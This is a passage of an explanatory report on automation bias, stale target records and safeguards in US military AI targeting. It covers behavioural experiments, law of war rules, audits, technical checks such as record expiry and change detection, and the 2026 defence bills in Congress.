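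Across all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public followed the advice when it was wrong.

These figures understate how much the advice influenced participants, because some had already chosen the wrong answer and had no right answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public), then among participants who were right at first, about 10 percent of cadets and about 35 percent of the public changed their answer.

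Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. There is little support in their own model for the effect of the AI lessons. Cadets knew more about AI, but neither background in AI nor trust in it had a detectable effect in the model on following wrong advice. The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and many more of them studied science or engineering.

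The description of the adviser affected the cadets more than the public. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rate hardly changed. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, because the researchers had made it right or wrong at random in both cases. The cadets had to trust the claim about testing, much as an officer has to trust a target record marked "revalidated".

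### A robot that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a much stronger effect. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone campaign. In each round, participants saw eight greyscale pictures of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had.

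After participants gave an answer, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and their decision about firing 61.9 percent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for their first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, which is not much better than guessing.

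If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, those numbers suggest that participants gave up a right answer about 53 percent of the time and a wrong one about 72 percent of the time. They had some sense of when they were mistaken, but they still often followed wrong advice.

| Participants | Switched to the wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with wrong advice | The same, among people who were right at first |
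|---|---|---|
| 236 cadets, aircraft | 8% | about 10% |
| 702 young members of the public, aircraft | 18% | about 35% |
| 135 volunteers, drone simulation | about 38% | about 53% |

The last column and the 38 percent are estimates from the published totals. One plausible reason for the gap between the experiments is that the aircraft's features were enough to determine the right answer, while participants in the drone simulation had to rely on their memory of a symbol. Those participants were also more likely to defer to the robot when they were unsure of themselves or thought it was intelligent. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

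Giving in to the robot may have been reasonable. A person who is right 72 percent of the time should side with a disagreeing adviser who is right more often, and these participants could not measure the robot's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that people readily trust an unproven machine. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment as a model of real military targeting.

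### Officers' stated trust

Senior officers are harder to recruit, and researchers have mostly asked them for opinions. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many with decades of service. Each officer rated how much they would trust AI in nine invented scenarios, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The scenarios varied the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy, the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and four other features.

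Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Heavy civilian casualties lowered trust the most, to 0.47. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable.

This is good evidence that officers don't trust AI unconditionally. But the officers received no advice, so the survey provides no rate of automation bias to compare with the others. Lushenko also notes that it left out the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve systems they don't trust, so low trust may not keep a system out of use.

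None of the nine features was the age or source of the AI's data, so the survey didn't test whether either affects officers' trust.

### Explanations, practice and reliable machines

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explaining an AI's output can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made users question the output and verify it independently. For the captain, an explanation such as "rocket store, because trucks visit at night" could make a stale label more convincing. She would have something to check if the system showed "rocket store, one informant, 2016, no picture since" instead.

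A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and co-authors that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because failures keep people alert. People who only watch a screen may also lose the skills they need to step in.

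A more accurate machine can let fewer errors through even if its users catch none of them. Suppose one machine is wrong about 10 percent of targets and its alert users catch half the errors, so 5 percent get through. If a better machine is wrong about 1 percent, at most 1 percent can get through. The better machine does more harm only if the army relies on it for many more decisions. With ten times as many targets and no errors caught, it would let through twice as many errors as the first machine.

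The reviews' finding suggests that the experiments may overstate how watchful officers would be in practice. Advice in the aircraft test and the drone simulation was wrong half the time, and no army would keep such an unreliable system for long. An officer whose software has been right 500 times in a row may be less watchful than any of these volunteers.

### Rejecting correct advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice even when it should be followed. The crew of the Vincennes disregarded the correct altitude shown on their own displays, while the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification.

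Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias and that West Point had not reduced it. The count of rejections looks wrong, however. Cadets had 516 rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The reported 229 rejections would then be 89 percent of all correct advice, which makes sense only if they include rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

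Judging roughly by practice scores again, cadets would have started about 59 of the 258 rounds with a wrong answer. They switched to the right one in 29, so they rejected about half of the corrections they needed. The same calculation gives about 80 percent for the public. If these estimates are right, cadets made better use of good advice than the public did, as well as resisting more bad advice. The cadets' rejection rate would be higher than half if they found the timed rounds harder than practice.

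Both errors help explain why a person and a machine together can do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which Lushenko cites, found this result on average. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations tended to do better when the person alone was more accurate than the machine.

Suppose a machine judges 90 percent of targets correctly and an analyst 70 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 of every 100 targets, with the machine right in 27 of those cases and the analyst in seven. If the analyst settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will judge 80 of the 100 targets correctly, which is better than the analyst alone but worse than the machine. To beat the machine, the analyst has to choose correctly in more than 27 of the 34 disagreements.

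If the analyst relies on the same stale record as the system, both will reach the same wrong answer, and nothing will prompt the analyst to check again.

### From volunteers to targeting staff

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public, arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. The later study weakens that defence, since cadets scored far higher in practice and followed wrong advice about half as often. Experienced targeting staff could differ from cadets just as much, following wrong advice more often or less often. They know what a doubtful file looks like, but they also have superiors waiting for an answer and long experience of the software being right.

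Targeting staff also work in teams and follow procedures, while every participant in these experiments decided alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote them are at fault. An individual's score on an aircraft test won't reveal that kind of error.

All the wrong advice in these tests was explicit. People can also fail by doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure this. That error may matter more with old records, since some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to identify outdated intelligence.

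None of these experiments varied the age of the data. The harder aircraft rounds came closest, because they hid one of the three features completely and participants could not verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore excluded those rounds from their measure of automation bias. An officer with a stale record and no other source is in much the same position, so the 8 percent rate for cadets is probably a poor guide to how often she would approve the strike.

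Researchers have tested whether language models change their answers when they see the date of an outdated document. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment with people who approve targets.

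## Audits, rules and technical safeguards: what has been shown to work

Law and military doctrine require other checks on a target before an officer gives final approval. Auditors examine whether staff carry out these checks, and engineers can build some of them into the software.

### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one.

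The United States and Iran both signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't govern their war. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, still applies. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that customary law includes the duty to verify. The United States has criticised the study's methods and tends to describe the duty more loosely. In 1987 a State Department lawyer, Michael Matheson, endorsed the principle of taking all practicable precautions to reduce civilian deaths. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions, and under a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

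That presumption would not have helped the food market in our warehouse example, because the entry "rocket store" counts as available information. Only a duty to verify the entry gives staff a reason to check it.

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the UN war crimes prosecutor called the duty to verify targets high but not absolute. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. It added that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because they fail in a few. Nobody outside the US military can apply that test to Minab, because the error rate of the target database is not public. The committee also thought it inappropriate to blame senior leaders for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.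 If courts took the same view, they could find it hard to assign responsibility whenever one agency keeps the records and another does the bombing.

Marta Bo, a legal researcher, takes a stricter view in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She accepts that a missed precaution is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. In her view, failing to configure a targeting platform to use recent data would itself breach the duty to take precautions. A rule that covers only configuration would not address what reportedly happened before the Minab strike, when the platform warned people that its data was old and they went ahead.

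### Vetting, validation and no-strike lists

US targeting doctrine follows the vetting of intelligence with validation, which tests whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. For our warehouse, a vetter asks whether it holds rockets, and a validator asks whether destroying rockets there would be useful and lawful. If vetting is optional, as The Decoder reported, a target can pass validation on intelligence that nobody has rechecked.

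The Pentagon's current joint targeting doctrine is not public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the latest edition available online dates from 2018. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm and a chapter on AI, which describes possible systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target and warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of this reflects lessons from the war in Iran.

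A no-strike list names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals and schools. It protects a place only if the place is on the list and the attackers check it. In October 2015 a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but a US military investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list. The crew gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed the match in time.

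Software could have made that comparison in a fraction of a second. But the comparison would not have helped at Minab if the school was missing from the no-strike list. The school probably was missing if the military's records still showed a naval building there.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many of the autonomous ones before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, don't need the senior review.

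The directive covers weapons, so it largely leaves out software such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire at them. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a person complies with the directive, no matter how old the record those coordinates came from. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, found that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI can be used in reaching them.

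In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, and no revised directive appears to be public. In mid-September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as current policy.

### What auditors have found

Public audits have examined the Pentagon's organisation far more than its target records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose 2020 criticism of the target database came up in the Minab case, reported in 2022 that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, excluding classified ones. *Defense Command and Control*, a GAO report from April 2025, examined the effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services. It found no framework for tracking progress and reported that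 excessive classification made data harder to share.

GovCIO Media & Research's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* reports that in November 2026 US Strategic Command was still working to establish a registry of its AI models. If a command doesn't know which model versions it has used, it can't work out which targets a faulty one affected.

The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm programme in May 2026. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a platform to manage civilian-harm data had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026) adds that the inspector general found the work largely "inactive". In October, lawmakers wrote in a letter published by the Office of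 Rep. Crow (2026) that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had seven staff left, down from more than thirty.

These findings are good evidence that the Pentagon is less able to find and study its mistakes, but they don't show how many target records are wrong. Losing the data platform makes that number harder to find out, since a record of past incidents is the obvious place to look for strikes that went wrong because of old intelligence.

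### Expiry dates that block a record

An expiry date would make a target record unusable if nobody had observed the site for, say, two years. Unlike a flag on stale data, it would not depend on people acting on it.

No armed force has published a comparison of flags and blocks, but hospitals have faced the same choice. Doctors who prescribe by computer see frequent warnings about drug interactions, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode 49 to 96 percent of these warnings. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested something close to a block in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups, and in one group a program stopped almost all attempts to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous.

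Clinicians who encountered the block dropped the order in 111 of 194 cases (57 percent), compared with 20 of 148 (14 percent) in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

In targeting, the block would probably both stop attacks on some sites that are no longer military and delay attacks on depots that are full of rockets. If 600 of 1,000 planned targets have expired and each takes half an hour to recheck, the work takes 300 hours, or ten hours for a staff of thirty. A staff can easily spare that time before a war, but if it starts on the eve of an attack, it may have to leave targets out.

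An army could let commanders override the block if they give their name and a reason. This would weaken the block, but it would also let the army count overrides, and nobody has such a count for the Iran strikes. The period must run from when the site was last observed, not from when its entry was last edited.

### Links between databases

At Minab and Belgrade, the correct information was in one system, but the planners were using another. Linking databases lets software find conflicts between them.

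The US Treasury reported in January 2025 that temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths had helped it prevent or recover more than $31 million in improper payments to dead people in five months. But the list contains errors, and linking it to other systems spreads them. Social Security receives roughly three million reports of deaths a year and says it later corrects less than a third of one percent of them. Payments could therefore stop for close to 10,000 living people a year.

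Military databases are harder to link. Two agencies may give the same building different names or coordinates a few metres apart, so software can attach a note to the wrong building. Intelligence agencies also keep some databases separate to protect their sources. At the same conference as the Strategic Command official, Robert Shaffer of US Space Command said the toughest challenge was adopting AI, including giving it access to the material it needs in the right security environment. Officials there wanted links mainly for speed. A link catches errors only if the software shows the conflict to somebody who has time to resolve it.

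### Provenance and signed signals

Provenance records help with copied reports and with data whose age is hidden, and they let staff trace entries that came from a spoofed drone. The Pentagon already requires similar records for software written with AI. Under a rule that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule doesn't cover target data, but it suggests that the department considers such records practical. Provenance records take staff time to keep, and secrecy may prevent staff from naming a source. No published trial has measured whether officers reject more bad data when they can see its provenance.

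Digital signatures protect data in transit. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks that the code matches the message. Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, began a public service that does this in July 2025. A satellite sends its navigation message with a code and releases the key for that code shortly afterwards. A forger can't calculate a valid code before the key is released, and after that receivers no longer accept new codes made with it.

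Someone can still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it a moment later, which shifts the receiver's calculated position, and a signature does not prevent jamming. Changing satellites, ground software and thousands of receivers is also slow. The GAO reported in September 2024 that the Pentagon had been working on M-code, the US military's own encrypted signal, for more than two decades and that delays continued. A signature also certifies only who sent a message, so a target record with a valid signature can still be out of date.

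### Independent sensors

Comparing sensors is the safeguard with the best field evidence against false signals, because satellite pictures exposed the invented warships. However, requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more real targets. Suppose 100 rocket trucks are mixed with 2,000 civilian trucks, and each sensor detects 70 percent of the rocket trucks and wrongly marks 5 percent of the civilian ones. One sensor alone finds 70 rocket trucks and raises 100 false alarms. If an army accepts only what both sensors mark, and their errors are independent, it finds 49 rocket trucks and raises five false alarms. Requiring agreement therefore spares 95 civilian trucks from being wrongly marked but misses 21 more rocket trucks, which may fire on the army's troops.

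### Automatic change detection

Change-detection programs address stale records of fixed sites by comparing two pictures of a site taken at different times. Simple versions subtract one picture from the other, while trained versions learn to ignore differences caused by shadows, seasons and camera angles.

Trained versions do well on public tests. *Remote Sensing Image Change Detection with Transformers* (Chen, Qi and Shi, 2021) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 89 out of 100 on LEVIR-CD, a collection of 637 pairs of satellite pictures taken 5 to 14 years apart. But the people who labelled LEVIR-CD marked buildings that had appeared or disappeared. The building at Minab stayed in place and became a school, and the signs of that change were a fence, paint and a football pitch. A program trained on new and demolished buildings might ignore all three, and no program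 can detect a market hidden by a warehouse roof.

But even a modest detector could reduce the work. In the earlier calculation, 95 of 1,000 ten-year-old records were wrong. If a program flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the sound ones, staff have 257 records to check instead of 1,000, and 76 of the 257 are wrong. The program misses the other 19 wrong records, and staff may trust those more because it did not flag them. It would be safer to use the program to decide which sites to check first and still recheck each target before an attack.

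According to former military leaders, reviewers using the US version of this tool request a comparison when they notice an anomaly. Running the comparison on every target before approval would mean it no longer depends on someone becoming suspicious first.

### Refusal and tests with corrupted data

Having a model refuse unfamiliar inputs helps with distribution shift but not with stale records, and it leaves more cases for people to handle. The research on image models found that the method's guarantee weakens when the data change.

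Testing with deliberately corrupted data can measure all the other safeguards. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* proposes to judge military AI by five criteria, including the quality of its data and the preparation of its users, before anyone fields it. It accepts that a system may need thousands of simulated missions and that this will delay deployment. Some arithmetic shows why the number is so high. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below p when

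(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 independent tests without an error. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The result applies only to the conditions that the testers chose.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on this problem. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), began in 2019 and dealt with adversarial examples and poisoned data. Its researchers produced Armory, a shared platform for testing defences against attacks, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed deceptive patches in public places. In 2024 DARPA started passing these tools to the Pentagon's digital office. Earlier research often failed to compare defences under the same attack, and GARD made this easier. No published figures show that it has reduced errors in a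 fielded targeting system.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which DARPA launched in 2025, is meant to test equipment rather than laboratory models. It aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team would attack ground and air vehicles that use AI, combining poisoned data and deceptive patches with cyberattacks and electronic warfare, which is closer to what an enemy would do. No results appear to be public.

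Both programmes deal with deception, so neither is likely to reveal how a staff handles old records. An army could test that by adding known errors to a copy of its target database during an exercise, but no armed force has published the result of such a test. In a similar test of airports in 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security carried mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that the airports' ordinary statistics had not revealed. If an army planted 200 stale records and its staff and software caught 150, it could estimate their combined detection rate at between about 69 and 81 percent. The test would add little to the cost of the exercise.

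### Speed and checking

The case against stricter checks is strongest for moving targets. If a rocket truck stays in one place for an hour on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment, it will leave during a 30-minute recheck in 39 percent of cases and during a five-minute recheck in 8 percent. Trucks that escape may fire on soldiers or on a town, so any comparison of stricter and looser checks should include that harm.

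Strikes on most fixed sites can be delayed to check the surroundings for civilians. On 1 September 2026 an explosion killed five people at a wedding in Kuhestak, Iran. The lawmakers' October letter cites a Washington Post report that US weapons were aimed at a nearby communications complex and that one missed. The US has not accepted responsibility. If the report is right, the target data may have been sound, but a check of the area could have revealed the wedding guests, and the complex would still have been there the next day.

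Commanders sometimes want to hit many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can respond. Whether it would have been acceptable to delay strikes for rechecking on the first day in Iran depends on what each delayed strike would have achieved. But the United States chose when to start that war, so it had more control over its timing than an army under attack.

Defenders of automation argue that software can recheck more records than people can. If a database holds 100,000 sites and a person needs half an hour to check each one, a full review takes 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. If a program flags a quarter of the sites, as in the change-detection example, and people check only those, the review is a year's work for about six people. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that linking more systems and adding more AI could help. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022),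 Lewis and Ilachinski propose programs that warn when civilians enter the area or when software may have confused the target with something else.

Speeding up the work can also remove some errors. According to Lyngaas, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital chief, said in March that before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. They could have mistyped a coordinate at each transfer. Stanley presented the change as a gain in speed and gave no error rates from before or after it.

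Critics are mainly concerned with how armies use the time that AI saves. An army could spend it on checking, but the Pentagon has advertised its software mainly as a way to strike faster. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional commission in September that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the present approach to sprinting with scissors. Just Security argues that AI that could better protect civilians remains a low priority and is underfunded.

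The two sides disagree less about the technology than about how armies will use it. Both could accept a rule that requires software to check every record, forbids an attack on a fixed site based on an old record until someone has looked at the site again, and lets commanders act faster against a launcher about to fire. Nobody has published a trial of such a rule. Palantir's new checks in Maven are the closest thing to such a rule in use, and their results are secret.

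### The 2026 bills in Congress

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them, and MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes the record-keeping in Schiff's bill. The table lists the requirements most relevant to bad data.

| Bill | Sponsors | Requirement |
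|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Tests with realistic numbers of civilians present; records of how targets were selected |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Error rates no higher than those of trained human operators |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs |
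| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design and training that help operators understand the system and its context |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | A study of how AI affects the performance and skills of staff |

None of these requirements sets a maximum age for a target record or calls for the target to be checked again before an attack. Gillibrand's rule would probably not catch a confident recommendation based on a stale record, because such a recommendation is neither uncertain nor anomalous. The records Schiff proposes would help investigators after an attack. Just Security also notes that the bills do not specify how much time and information a reviewer needs.

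Slotkin's comparison with human operators is the most measurable requirement, but it requires a large test. If people and software are both wrong about 5 percent of the time, testers need about 5,900 cases for the people and 5,900 for the software to have a good chance of showing that the software's error rate is no more than one percentage point higher. The test would also have to include wrong records, because clean files would not show how either handles bad ones.

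Much of this moved into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it largely follows the proposals by Coons and Reed while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it would also write Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defence secretary could not drop the policy alone. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco) adds that the draft requires the Pentagon to verify AI models and keep a repository of incidents.

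A House subcommittee drafted language that goes beyond weapons to cover systems used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That description would fit Maven. The full House passed its bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, partly because Democrats objected to the military actions in Iran.

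Both chambers' drafts would also try to force the release of the Minab report. The Straits Times reports that the House version gives the Pentagon 30 days after the report is finished to send it to the committee. The Pentagon described the investigation as unfinished in October, and it could delay the deadline by continuing to do so.

None of the new proposals had become law by mid-November. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the new act's future as uncertain, with Congress still to negotiate and pass a final text. The previous year's act had already required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

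The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig expects Reed, a sponsor of the testing bill, to chair the Senate committee (*Defense Readout*, 2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
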